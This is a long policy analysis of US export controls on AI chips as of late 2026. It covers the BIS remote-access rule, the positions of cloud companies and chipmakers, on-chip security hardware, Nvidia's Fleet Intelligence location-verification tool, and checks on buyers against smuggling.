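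The rule that the Commerce Department announced on 16 November 2026 has two main parts. The first applies to data centres anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence to provide covered chips if it knows that the data centre will give companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. In H100s, the threshold is

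12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. Newer chips score higher, so fewer of them reach it. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, calls the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre that serves Chinese firms.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they share resources and work as a single system, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold simply by dividing the work among several buildings. Three linked sites that each rented 300 H100s to Chinese customers would each be well below the threshold, at 4.7 million units, but their combined 14.2 million would exceed it. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought chips for European customers cannot freely reassign them to Chinese customers.

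The second part requires a licence to send covered chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a high risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports on the shipments. The exemption does not cover the first part of the rule, so an American hyperscaler can stock a data centre in Singapore without a licence but still can't provide large amounts of computing power there to a Chinese company.

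The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). It also finally removed most of the diffusion rule from the regulations.

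The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. According to Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026), Nvidia is applying the rule worldwide and supports efforts in Congress to put it into law. China has threatened countermeasures. The public can comment until 19 January 2027. No large American cloud company had taken a prominent position by early December.

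A location check would do little to enforce the first part of the rule, because it can show that a chip is still in Johor but not which customer is using it over the internet. To learn that, a supplier needs to know its customer's customers, including who ultimately owns them. The 2024 proposal would have made American cloud companies collect much of this information. The new rule leaves suppliers to find it out themselves or refuse business that looks risky.

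### Why foreign neoclouds have the most to lose

Some sellers of Nvidia chips quickly told neoclouds that they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Nvidia itself had earlier ruled out only customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms. That limit would not keep a supplier within the new rule, because a neocloud with 10,000 H100s that rented 10% of them to Chinese companies would provide 15.8 million units, well over the threshold.

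Garcia Herrero writes that Chinese companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia. A neocloud that built a data centre for a Chinese customer cannot easily find another customer. Since the rule took effect, sellers have put thousands of B300s on the market, many originally meant for data centres serving Chinese firms. Rental prices for the chip fell about 7% in a month. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that Asian operators are trying to sell their capacity to American customers.

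A hyperscaler can absorb such a loss more easily because it has customers in many countries and sells storage, software and databases as well as accelerator time. If one market closes, it can use the next shipment of chips elsewhere. It already employs people to check customers and prepare reports for regulators, so a new rule adds less to its costs than to those of a company with one data centre and a small staff.

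Where a company is headquartered can matter more than its size. An American neocloud equipping a data centre in Malaysia has the same exemption as Microsoft, but a Malaysian company of any size needs a licence. While the Malaysian company waits, its American competitors can offer capacity to the same local customers. Nvidia applied a similar distinction on 30 November, when it made its location software compulsory only for neoclouds based outside the United States.

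These advantages explain why hyperscalers may accept rules that burden their competitors or suppliers, but they don't prove that any company supported a rule for that reason. The companies also opposed rules that would have given them an advantage over smaller competitors. Microsoft had a good chance of getting special status under the diffusion rule, and Amazon could have met the customer-identification rule more easily than most. In both cases, they seem to have cared more about losing foreign customers than about gaining that advantage.

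### Microsoft's case for controls in hardware

In November 2020 Microsoft, with OpenAI, proposed to BIS that sensitive technology should enforce export controls itself. No chipmaker has gone as far since. The government would decide who could use a technology and for what, and software and hardware would apply those decisions continuously after the sale. Microsoft (2020) suggested software that checked users' identities, and hardware roots of trust that required authorisation before code or data could pass through the equipment. It compared the secure processors involved to those that protect payments on phones and prevent cheating on game consoles.

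This was a surprising proposal from a company that sells cloud services to foreign governments and businesses. It would have given the US government a continuing say over how customers used American technology, which is what chipmakers say foreign buyers fear. A system that blocks unauthorised code also resembles the expiring operating licences and remote disabling that Nvidia rejected in 2025.

Microsoft had a commercial reason for preferring controls that blocked particular users over controls that blocked whole products. When BIS was considering new controls on emerging technologies, Microsoft warned that controls based only on performance would cut American companies off from foreign markets, even in allied countries. The CNAS proposal of 2024 offered chipmakers a similar bargain. A hyperscaler gives up less than a chipmaker by accepting it, because the hyperscaler already controls the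 machines its customers use, whereas a company that buys an accelerator expects to control it.

Microsoft returned to the idea of a compulsory safeguard in a May 2023 policy paper, which proposed that AI systems controlling critical infrastructure, such as power grids, should run only in licensed data centres. The operators of these data centres could intervene if other safeguards failed. Microsoft said that smaller operators could qualify too, though its own data centres would probably have been among the first to do so. The safeguard relied on the data centre's operator and did not require new features in the chip.

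Neither proposal mentioned location verification. Microsoft has taken no prominent public position on the Chip Security Act, and Amazon, Google and Oracle have taken none on mandatory location verification or any other on-chip governance feature. All four belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, but its warning about tracking requirements is not binding on individual members.

The hyperscalers probably have little to gain by taking a public position on location checks. The checks would be a small burden for them, since they know where their chips are and governments know where most of their large data centres are. Opposing the checks could make the companies look as if they had something to hide, while supporting them could annoy foreign customers and could have annoyed Nvidia before it changed its policy in November 2026.

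The table gives each company's position, with Nvidia's for comparison. "None" means the company had taken no prominent public position by early December 2026.

| Company | Customer identification (2024) | Diffusion rule (2025) | GAIN AI Act (2025) | Remote-access rule (2026) | On-chip features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Wanted it narrower | Accepted it, then opposed the tiers and caps | Supported | None; opposed a blanket ban in 2024 | Proposed hardware controls in 2020; none on location checks |
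| Amazon | Opposed | None; a trade group asked for a review | Reportedly supported in private | None | None |
| Google | None; a trade group opposed it | Objected to the burden on US clouds | None | None | None |
| Oracle | None | Opposed | None | None | None |
| Nvidia | None | Opposed | Opposed | Supports putting it into law | Accepts location software, rejects kill switches |

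## AMD, Intel and the cloud companies that design their own chips

A legal requirement for location checks would apply to any American designer whose accelerators are fast enough, not only to Nvidia. AMD and Intel also sell chips to other companies, but they have said much less publicly than Nvidia about checking where those chips go. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, so a location check would be a very small burden to them. A check on what the chips were computing, however, could expose their most valuable work.

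### AMD

AMD sells data-centre accelerators under the Instinct name. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, has spoken about export controls but has taken no prominent position on location checks. In May 2025, a day after AMD projected that the controls would cost it $1.5 billion, she called for a balance between national security and "the widest possible adoption" of American technology, according to Tom's Hardware. That principle could favour location checks if they opened more markets to American chips, or count against them if they deterred buyers.

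AMD has lobbied on the Chip Security Act since at least the third quarter of 2025, according to Quiver Quantitative, which compiles lobbying disclosures. It spent $1.47 million on lobbying that quarter, $1.67 million the next and $990,000 in the first quarter of 2026. These totals cover everything AMD lobbied on, including corporate tax. A U.S. Senate filing also lists the GAIN AI Act. Companies have to disclose which bills they lobby on but not whether they support them, so the filings don't show AMD's position on either bill.

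The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include AMD, Intel and Nvidia, came out against the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its president, John Neuffer, said it could not support "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms", according to DQIndia's *Semiconductor Industry Association statement on Chip Security Act*. In June, NBC News reported that the association still strongly opposed the bill and thought rushing to legislate could undermine trust in American chips.

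An association's statement is a poor guide to what each member's engineers think. Bill Foster, the bill's Democratic co-leader, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the measures. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). AMD may hold a similar view, since IAPS judged in 2024 that its chips probably have the necessary security modules.

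AMD has not publicised a location service for its accelerators. The *Legal information* page in its Instinct documentation makes customers responsible for obeying export laws. AMD checks people who open accounts on its website, and its *Export Compliance Information* lists the use of a private VPN, which hides a user's location, among the reasons an account may fail the check. These checks help control who can download software and documents, but they can't show where a chip is.

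AMD also has a diversion problem, though the best-known recent case involved radio chips rather than accelerators. In September 2026 a semiconductor analyst said the government should investigate AMD for "treason" because restricted radio chips were apparently available in China. A seller there had allegedly quoted $1,000 for a $36,000 part for use in a crowdfunding project. AMD blamed diversion, according to *Leading semiconductor analyst says AMD should be investigated for 'treason'* (Shilov, 2026). Signal timing would be less useful for such parts than for accelerators, because many of them go into radar and radio equipment that never connects to the internet.

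### Intel

Intel has much less accelerator business to protect. It missed its target of selling $500 million of its Gaudi accelerators in 2024. Its main stake in these rules may be as a manufacturer, since it also wants to make chips that other companies design. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version of the Chip Security Act offered in June, excluded companies that only fabricate a chip. Intel would have had duties for its Gaudi chips but not for accelerators it only manufactured for other companies.

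There is little public evidence of Intel's view. Legis1 reports that Intel spent $970,000 on in-house lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, but that total does not show what position, if any, Intel took on location checks. The US government has owned about a tenth of Intel since August 2025, which could make the company more willing to accept a government request but also make foreign buyers more suspicious of any feature it added.

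Intel sells a service that comes close to what an outside inspector would need. Intel Trust Authority, launched in 2023, checks attestations for customers who run sensitive work on someone else's cloud, so they can confirm that a machine is genuine and runs the expected software without relying on the cloud operator's word. Intel designed the service to protect customers' data. It does not verify a machine's location, and the customer rather than a government requests the check.

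### Going first or waiting

A smaller seller might hope to win customers by offering a chip that can prove its location before Nvidia requires this of its own chips. In an October 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) suggested that American and Malaysian officials develop priority customs clearance for advanced chips with anti-diversion mechanisms. If AMD had been the only company with such a mechanism, only its customers would have benefited. But faster clearance is a small reward when the export licence causes most of the delay, and Cotton wrote only that the procedures "may be beneficial".

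The cost of the engineering would not have stopped AMD. By the IAPS estimate given earlier, fifty timing servers would cost at most $1.1 million over three years. If AMD sold 100,000 accelerators abroad in that time, this would come to

$1,100,000 / 100,000 = $11 per chip.

Nvidia would pay less per chip because it sells more of them, but neither figure matters for a product that costs thousands of dollars.

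Adding governance features was a larger commercial risk for AMD than for Nvidia. A customer who moves from Nvidia to AMD already has to adapt software written for CUDA. A feature that worried the customer would have been another reason to stay with Nvidia, which had vocally opposed kill switches and backdoors. AMD could let Nvidia handle the political argument, then copy whatever buyers and officials accepted.

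Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that non-US neoclouds must use its location software, which supports BIS audits, according to IANS. This made it more attractive for AMD to wait before requiring similar checks, at least for a while, because neoclouds that object can still ask AMD for chips. Some of these neoclouds will dislike reporting to an American company, but others will be planning to divert the chips. If AMD's accelerators then turned up in China, AMD would find it hard to argue that checks were impractical when its main competitor was already running them.

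AMD's largest contracts give it less reason to worry about either outcome. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy six gigawatts of AMD processors, measured by the electricity they draw, over five years, and AMD expects the deal to bring in tens of billions of dollars, according to the Revolving Door Project. OpenAI also has an option on about 10% of AMD's shares. A large American customer like OpenAI has little to fear from a location check. AMD would probably do best under a rule that bound every seller on the same day, because it would then lose no customers to Nvidia by complying. It has not said publicly that it wants such a rule.

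### Who makes, houses and uses the cloud companies' chips

Google first used its Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, in its own data centres in 2015. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta followed with their own accelerators, partly to pay less to Nvidia. TSMC manufactures all four companies' chips. The table shows the usual arrangement up to 2025, before Google began delivering TPUs to customers' buildings.

| Chip | Designer | Owner and location | Main uses |
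|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google, with Broadcom | Google, in its own or leased data centres | Google's models and services; rental to cloud customers such as Anthropic |
| Trainium | Amazon's Annapurna Labs | Amazon, in its own data centres | Rental to cloud customers, above all Anthropic; Amazon's own models |
| Maia | Microsoft | Microsoft, in its own data centres | Microsoft's AI services, including OpenAI models it hosts |
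| MTIA | Meta, with Broadcom | Meta, in its own data centres | Ranking posts and advertisements |

When a cloud company designs its own chips and keeps them in its own data centers, its employees install, repair and eventually destroy them. The company also controls the firmware, and there is no buyer who might resell the hardware. A customer in Singapore who rents an Amazon Trainium chip never handles it. Adding a location check therefore puts few chip sales at risk, although the company could still lose rental customers.

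A company can know where a chip is without being able to prove it to anyone else. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares five ways of checking a chip's location and assesses whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. Inventory software, which large data centres already use, failed at least on security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing did.

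A hyperscaler could easily add signal timing, because it has servers at known locations all over the world. But if it ran those servers itself, the company under inspection would be taking the measurements, and an outsider who distrusted its inventory would have as much reason to distrust its timing measurements.

Lawmakers have been willing to rely on companies' own statements in some cases. Huizenga's text keeps the 2025 draft's option for American companies to certify that they still have all their chips, but also requires them to control repair and disposal. It exempts chips inside the United States. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the costs of an earlier version in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). It expected companies without an export licence to already have the information the department might request. It put their cost below $214 million a year, the legal threshold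 for a significant mandate, and gave no more precise figure.

A hyperscaler with data centres in Dublin and Tokyo could comply with such a law mainly through paperwork, but a chipmaker that sells its chips could not, because it no longer controls them after the sale.

### Titan, Nitro and Caliptra

The cloud companies already build much of the security hardware that governance features would need. They built it to protect their own machines and their customers' data.

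In 2017 Google announced Titan, a small security chip on a server's circuit board that checks the start-up firmware before the main processor runs it. Each Titan gets its own keys at the factory, and Google keeps a register of them, so it can verify that a machine is genuine and its firmware is intact. Google built Titan to stop attackers or dishonest suppliers from slipping altered machines or firmware into its data centres.

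Amazon's Nitro, introduced in 2017, is a set of cards, a security chip and a thin layer of software that together separate customers from one another and from Amazon. Amazon says that none of its staff can log in to a Nitro server to read a customer's data. Nitro can also create an enclave, a sealed compartment on the server's main processor, and sign a statement identifying the program running in it. A customer can withhold a decryption key until it receives a signed statement identifying the expected program. The statement covers only the program in the enclave, so it can't verify a training run on the Trainium chips alongside that processor.

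Caliptra differs from both because competitors share it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced this open design for a root of trust in 2022, and any designer can build it into a processor or accelerator. It works roughly as follows:

1. The factory gives each chip a secret that never leaves it.
2. At start-up, Caliptra takes a hash of the firmware and combines it with the secret to derive a signing key. Altered firmware gets a different key, and the accompanying certificate reveals the change.
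3. The chip uses the signing key for attestation.

Caliptra is more useful for tracking accelerators because it is part of the accelerator's own silicon, so its identity moves with the chip. Titan and Nitro's security chip sit on the circuit board, and someone who moved an accelerator to a different server could leave the identity behind.

Given suitable software, any of these parts could sign the replies that location verification needs. None of them measures distance or counts the computation in a training run. They could attest to the firmware that did the counting, but this is useful only if the inspector also knows what that firmware does. An open design helps here because an outsider can read Caliptra's code, whereas Titan's users mostly depend on Google's description. The outsider would still have to confirm that the factory made the chip to the published design.

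Caliptra already lets a chip's owner require another signature on Caliptra's firmware in addition to the manufacturer's. This kind of joint approval could protect customers from a secret order to a chipmaker.

These products increasingly hide data from the operator. On 9 November 2026 Google introduced a TPU configuration that protects sensitive data during processing, according to EconoTimes' *Google Adds Two TPU Systems for Sensitive Data and Large AI Workloads* (2026). The better such protection works, the less a cloud company can report about a customer's work, even if the law requires it. A meter inside the chip could still count operations without reading the data.

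### TPUs in other companies' data centres

Google's position is moving closer to Nvidia's as it supplies TPUs to other AI companies. In October 2025 it agreed to give Anthropic access to as many as a million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Two months later, Broadcom disclosed $21 billion in orders to supply Anthropic with complete TPU racks. By mid-2026, TPUs were also running in Meta's data centers (Tom's Hardware, *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*).

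Alphabet, Google's parent, recorded its first revenue from TPU systems delivered to customers' data centres in the quarter to June 2026. It expected only a small share of the revenue from these sales in 2026 and much more in 2027. Chief executive Sundar Pichai said computing power would go first to Google's frontier AI research, then to its products such as Search and YouTube, and then to cloud customers. These remarks come from a Taiwanese account of the earnings call, 台灣產經新聞網's *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (2026). It also reports that analysts had cut their estimate of 2026 TPU output from about four million to three million because TSMC lacked packaging capacity.

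A company that cannot make enough chips for itself has little reason to fight for export sales, but that could change as supply grows. Google has reportedly courted cloud providers that Nvidia backs (Chen, 2026, *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers*). It also sells through a joint venture with the investment company Blackstone, according to *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026), which cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $84 billion in direct TPU sales in 2027. Evercore expects $75 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Evercore Sees Google TPU Sales Reaching $113 Billion in 2028*). Either figure would be nearly a fifth of the roughly $430 billion a year that Nvidia's data-centre business was bringing in by late 2026.

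On 27 October 2026, Google and Oracle announced that Oracle's cloud would offer Google's TPUs from 2027. The companies did not disclose the capacity, price or models, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). Oracle, rather than Google, will deal with the customers who rent the chips.

Export law treats a fast TPU much like a fast GPU. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, performs about 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance of

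4,614 × 8 ≈ 36,900,

more than twice the H100's score. Under the November 2026 remote-access rule, a data centre would need only about 325 Ironwoods serving Chinese companies to cross the threshold.

Google's sales to Anthropic, Meta and Oracle have not so far given it the smuggling problem that Nvidia has. These buyers are large American companies that could probably attest to their own chips under Huizenga's text. They have reputations to protect and no obvious reason to resell hardware they are short of. If Google sold to a small neocloud in Malaysia, it would face the same choice as Nvidia, and would need a check that worked in a building it did not control, even if the owner lied.

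OpenAI, by contrast, is commissioning chips. In October 2025 it announced that it would design accelerators with Broadcom and deploy ten gigawatts of them by the end of 2029, in its own facilities and those of partners. OpenAI will help decide what goes into the chips and will also train its models on them. Huizenga's text puts duties on whoever designs a chip. When an AI developer and Broadcom develop one together, a regulator would have to work out which of them is the designer.

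### Checking others and being checked

Location verification reveals that a chip is in Iowa. A usage report could reveal how large a model its owner is training. Suppose a company runs 100,000 accelerators, each averaging 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second. Together they perform

100,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second.

The company would pass the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about three days and would have used roughly 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> after ninety. A competitor who obtained the daily totals could learn things that developers treat as trade secrets: the approximate size of the next model, when the run started, and whether it failed and was restarted.

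A feature that limited training could stop Google's own work. Pichai put frontier research first when allocating TPUs, and a chip that slowed down after a set amount of computation, or needed an outsider's permission to continue, would interfere with that research. Merchant chipmakers have less at stake. Nvidia also trains models, but it earns most of its money when other companies train theirs.

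Cloud customers would have their own objections. Anthropic, which rents from Google, and Meta both develop models that compete with Google's. Neither would want a TPU to send Google, or a government through Google, a continuous record of its training. The usual proposal is for the chip to sign a total that only an agreed inspector can read, but customers would have to trust Google's firmware not to send it to anyone else.

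Huizenga's June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act no longer lists workload verification among the methods to assess, although it lets the Commerce Department consider any other method it thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The text also exempts chips in the United States, so it would not affect most of the American companies' largest training runs. Google or Microsoft could endorse it without accepting any new scrutiny of their models.

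An agreement between governments to limit AI training would need to require inspections in places the bill doesn't cover. Shavit's 2023 plan, for example, would have inspectors examine chips in a developer's own data centres. The inspectors might include foreigners, who would have no reason to accept an American company's attestation about itself. A company that helped keep Nvidia's chips out of China could refuse to admit these inspectors without contradicting itself.

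Microsoft's 2020 proposal for controls built into hardware would have restricted users. It did not include an outside check on what Microsoft itself was training, and neither did OpenAI's 2024 call for more secure accelerators.

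## Nvidia's optional location tool and other voluntary measures, 2025 to 2026

In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in. It released the software for free in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. Using it was optional until that November, when Nvidia made it compulsory for non-US neoclouds. During 2026 Nvidia also reportedly inspected customers' data centres and cut its list of approved buyers in Asia. There is little public evidence that any of these measures caught smugglers.

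### The December 2025 announcement

Reuters first reported the location feature on 9 December, citing unnamed sources. Its report, which The Standard ran as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, said Nvidia had been demonstrating the feature privately for some months. Nvidia described the software in a blog post the next day, but presented it as a way to keep large numbers of GPUs running. The software would warn data-centre operators about overheating, power spikes and failing parts. Nvidia mentioned location only to explain that a dashboard could group machines "enrolled in the same physical or cloud locations".

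Nvidia had good reason to play down the location check. President Trump had said that week that he would allow H200 sales to China, where officials already suspected that American chips contained hidden tracking. In its post, Nvidia said that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". It worded this denial narrowly, as it had in August, ruling out tracking built into the chip but not tracking by software that the customer had agreed to install.

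### How the software works

Customers install a small program, called an agent, on each server, and Nvidia runs the online service that receives the agent's data. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. The customer creates an enrolment token, a code that links a server to the customer's account, and uses it to register the agent.
2. The agent reads data from the server and its GPUs and sends it to Nvidia.
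3. Once a day, or when the customer asks, the GPU signs a measurement of its firmware. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurement with the correct values and returns a pass or a fail.
4. Nvidia's servers use the delay in communicating with the machine to estimate where it is.

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains enrolment, and Nvidia's release post of May 2026 describes the attestation. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the location estimate would be about as good as those of other internet-based services, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

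The agent sends far more data than a location check needs. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists each GPU's serial number, the server's public internet address, temperatures, power use, and the share of time that the GPU's tensor cores (the circuits that do most AI arithmetic) are busy. Nvidia could use these figures to roughly estimate how much computation a customer was doing, which is much of what a usage report would reveal. A customer who willingly sends Nvidia this data has little privacy reason to object to a location check, unless they worry that a government will see the results.

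Nvidia has explained the tool's attestation in more detail than its timing check. The release post does not describe the location estimate, and the published list of machine details has no field for location or reply time, so it is unclear whether the GPU itself signs the timed reply. If it doesn't, a smuggler could use a server in Malaysia to answer the timing requests quickly and pass the attestation requests on to a GPU in China. The GPU would then pass the identity check while appearing to be in Malaysia. Reuters reported that the location feature used the GPU's confidential-computing functions, which protect data during processing and include attestation, so Nvidia may have linked the timing check to attestation.

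### Which chips it covers

The May release supported the Hopper, Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations of data-centre GPU. A later version added the older Ampere and Ada Lovelace generations, according to the release notes in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence*. In the May release, attestation worked only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For older chips, the service had to rely on the serial number that the agent reported. The server's owner controls the agent and can alter its open-source code.

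Smugglers have often dealt in those older chips. A November 2025 indictment concerned 400 A100s, which are Ampere chips, and a case announced the next month involved H100s and H200s, which are Hopper chips. An Nvidia official told Reuters that Blackwell had more security features for attestation than its predecessors. But supporters of the Chip Security Act point to location prototypes that ran on the H100, so the limit may partly reflect Nvidia's choice of what to support.

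### Who sees the data

The customer sees its machines on a dashboard and decides which of its staff have access. When a cloud company rents GPUs to a tenant, the company and the tenant can each set alerts that the other can't see. The service keeps data for a year unless the customer chooses another period. Nvidia calls the data "customer managed", but Nvidia runs the servers that receive the data, and an American court could order it to hand over what it holds.

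Customers can use the agent without the remote service, because sending readings to it is optional, according to Nvidia's *Architecture*. In offline mode, the agent writes its readings only to local files (Nvidia, 2026). Even an enrolled machine can stop reporting for innocent reasons, and Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* tells customers to check whether a firewall is blocking the connection.

Nvidia said in December 2025 that the service could only read data and that the GPUs had no feature that would let Nvidia or anyone else disable them remotely. "There is no kill switch," it added. Tom's Hardware concluded in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* that if Nvidia found smuggled GPUs in China, it could not switch them off, though the data might help it work out how they got there. Outsiders can check the agent's published code, but not the GPU's firmware.

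### What a customer can prove

A cloud company can produce an inventory report to show that it still has its chips. Since version 1.5, it has been able to request the report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature, so an auditor can confirm that nobody altered the report after Nvidia issued it.

The signature does not show that the report is complete, because customers can limit a report to chosen groups of machines, according to the user guide. In early versions, customers also assigned machines to locations themselves, so a careless or dishonest employee could have listed a server under the wrong country. Nvidia later changed the tool so that the agent assigns locations. An auditor would do better to start with the serial numbers on Nvidia's delivery records and ask the customer to account for each one.

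Some of those chips will be missing from the service, and an optional tool gives the auditor little idea why. They may be in storage, on a network with no internet connection, or in the hands of a customer who never wanted the software. A smuggler simply doesn't install it. Suppose a fraction *d* of all chips has been diverted and none of these is enrolled, while a fraction *u* of the legitimate chips is. The probability that a silent chip has been diverted is then

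*d* / (*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *u*)).

If 1% of chips have been diverted and a tenth of legitimate chips are enrolled, the probability that a chip that doesn't report its location was diverted is about 1.1%, so an auditor learns almost nothing from a missing report. The probability rises to about 17% if 95% of legitimate chips are enrolled, and to roughly 50% if 99% are. Investigators need that improvement because BIS cannot send people to look for every chip whose owner has ignored an optional program. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained.

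Enrolment seems to have stayed low. Nvidia said at the end of November 2026 that Fleet Intelligence was monitoring more than 100,000 GPUs. Its data-centre business had revenue of $107.6 billion in its most recent quarter. Even at a generous $100,000 per GPU, that would be

$107,600,000,000 / $100,000 ≈ 1.1 million GPUs,

so the tool covered the equivalent of less than a tenth of one quarter's sales. The software had been on general release for only about six months, and the largest cloud companies have monitoring tools of their own, so low enrolment does not show that customers distrusted it. Nor does it show that they wanted a way to prove compliance. The chief scientist of Lambda, an American cloud company that tested the software early, praised its setup and its warnings of failing hardware.

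Easier exports might have persuaded more companies to enrol. International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server seller with a base in Malaysia, told CRN it would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia offered customers no such benefit when it released the software in May.

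### The argument over making it compulsory

Nvidia argues for customer control on grounds of security and trust. In August 2025 it wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", as Export Compliance Daily reported. In December it responded to that concern by disclosing the software, promising to publish the agent's code and letting customers decide whether to install it. Disclosure and open code would address the fear of a secret function just as well if the tool were compulsory, so this part of Nvidia's case doesn't justify letting customers refuse it.

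Consent matters more for trust, because a foreign cloud company can defend an optional maintenance tool to its customers and government more easily than a check that the United States requires. The company can also remove the software if Nvidia changes the terms. Honest customers value that freedom, but it also makes the tool easy for smugglers to avoid.

Critics argued that Nvidia had already done the difficult part. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, wrote that Nvidia was offering a location service but that there was no "mandatory, standardized requirement to use it". The probabilities above support her argument if the requirement brings nearly all legitimate chips into the system. But she was too confident that delay-based checks are hard to cheat, since an attacker might extract a chip's key or answer the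 timing requests from another machine.

In October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling. According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Nvidia did not answer directly but sent a statement that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion of controlled US products", which it called "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. Nvidia had also declined to elaborate on the question when Reuters reported on the tool in December 2025.

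The statement changed Nvidia's position slightly, since Jensen Huang had said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. It is also hard to reconcile with the estimates given earlier that the chips smuggled into China in 2024 equalled about 70% of the most Huawei could make in 2025. Those estimates are uncertain, and Nvidia may have been counting the many accelerators that China bought legally. But Nvidia could have said so if it thought its tool could not stop smuggling, and it would have had to explain why customers could refuse the tool if it thought otherwise.

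### Site visits and checks on buyers

Nvidia also used older methods that don't depend on features in the chip. According to the Financial Times, it drew up a list of approved customers in Asia in 2026, after pressure from Washington. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* reports that Nvidia sent staff to data centres, verified contracts and interviewed the chips' intended users. Nvidia wanted to find out whether a buyer was a real business or a shell company set up to pass GPUs on to China. The new list had fewer than half as many customers as before.

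Before chips ship, contract checks and interviews can expose a buyer who has no plausible use for them. A visit after delivery can establish whether the chips arrived, but a customer who knows the date can borrow hardware for the visit and return it afterwards. Checking each GPU's signed identity during the visit would make this harder on chips that support attestation. In the CSET simulations described earlier, visits were no more cost-effective than signal timing.

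The approved list is the best public evidence, though indirect, that Nvidia's own checks had an effect. A company can fail a compliance inspection because of poor records, so losing approval does not prove that it smuggled anything. Tom's Hardware also reports that restricted chips have become scarcer in China, but it attributes this to arrests, raids and seizures in a crackdown by the United States and its allies. The effect of Nvidia's list is impossible to separate from that of the crackdown.

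Nvidia sells many of its GPUs through server makers and distributors, and depends on them to check their own buyers. The indictment over the 400 A100s shows how those checks can fail. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers bought GPUs from vendors through a front company in Tampa, Florida, called Janford Realtor, according to Fortune (2025). The name suggests a real estate business, which would be an unusual buyer of data-centre GPUs. Two shipments allegedly reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and law enforcement disrupted the third and fourth.

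A distributor's checks are even less useful if its own managers are involved in diverting products. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $510 million of servers containing Nvidia products. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, noted in a letter of 1 June that Nvidia still listed Super Micro as a partner (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She asked whether the audit committee of Nvidia's board had since reviewed Nvidia's checks on customers and its monitoring of products after sale.

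In her letter, she also explains why a seller can't protect itself by knowing as little as possible. Many export rules depend on what a company knows about a buyer. Under BIS guidance, a seller who goes ahead despite an unexplained warning sign may be treated as having known of a violation, and deliberately ignoring bad news can make a penalty worse. Site visits and Fleet Intelligence both create warning signs that Nvidia would then have to act on. Refusing to collect the information is also risky, and it became riskier as prosecutors brought more cases.

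Contract terms add a penalty for smuggling but do not help identify smugglers. Nvidia's driver licence has long required customers to obey US export rules, which smugglers have already decided to break. AMD relies on similar terms and on account checks. Intel's attestation service does not cover location.

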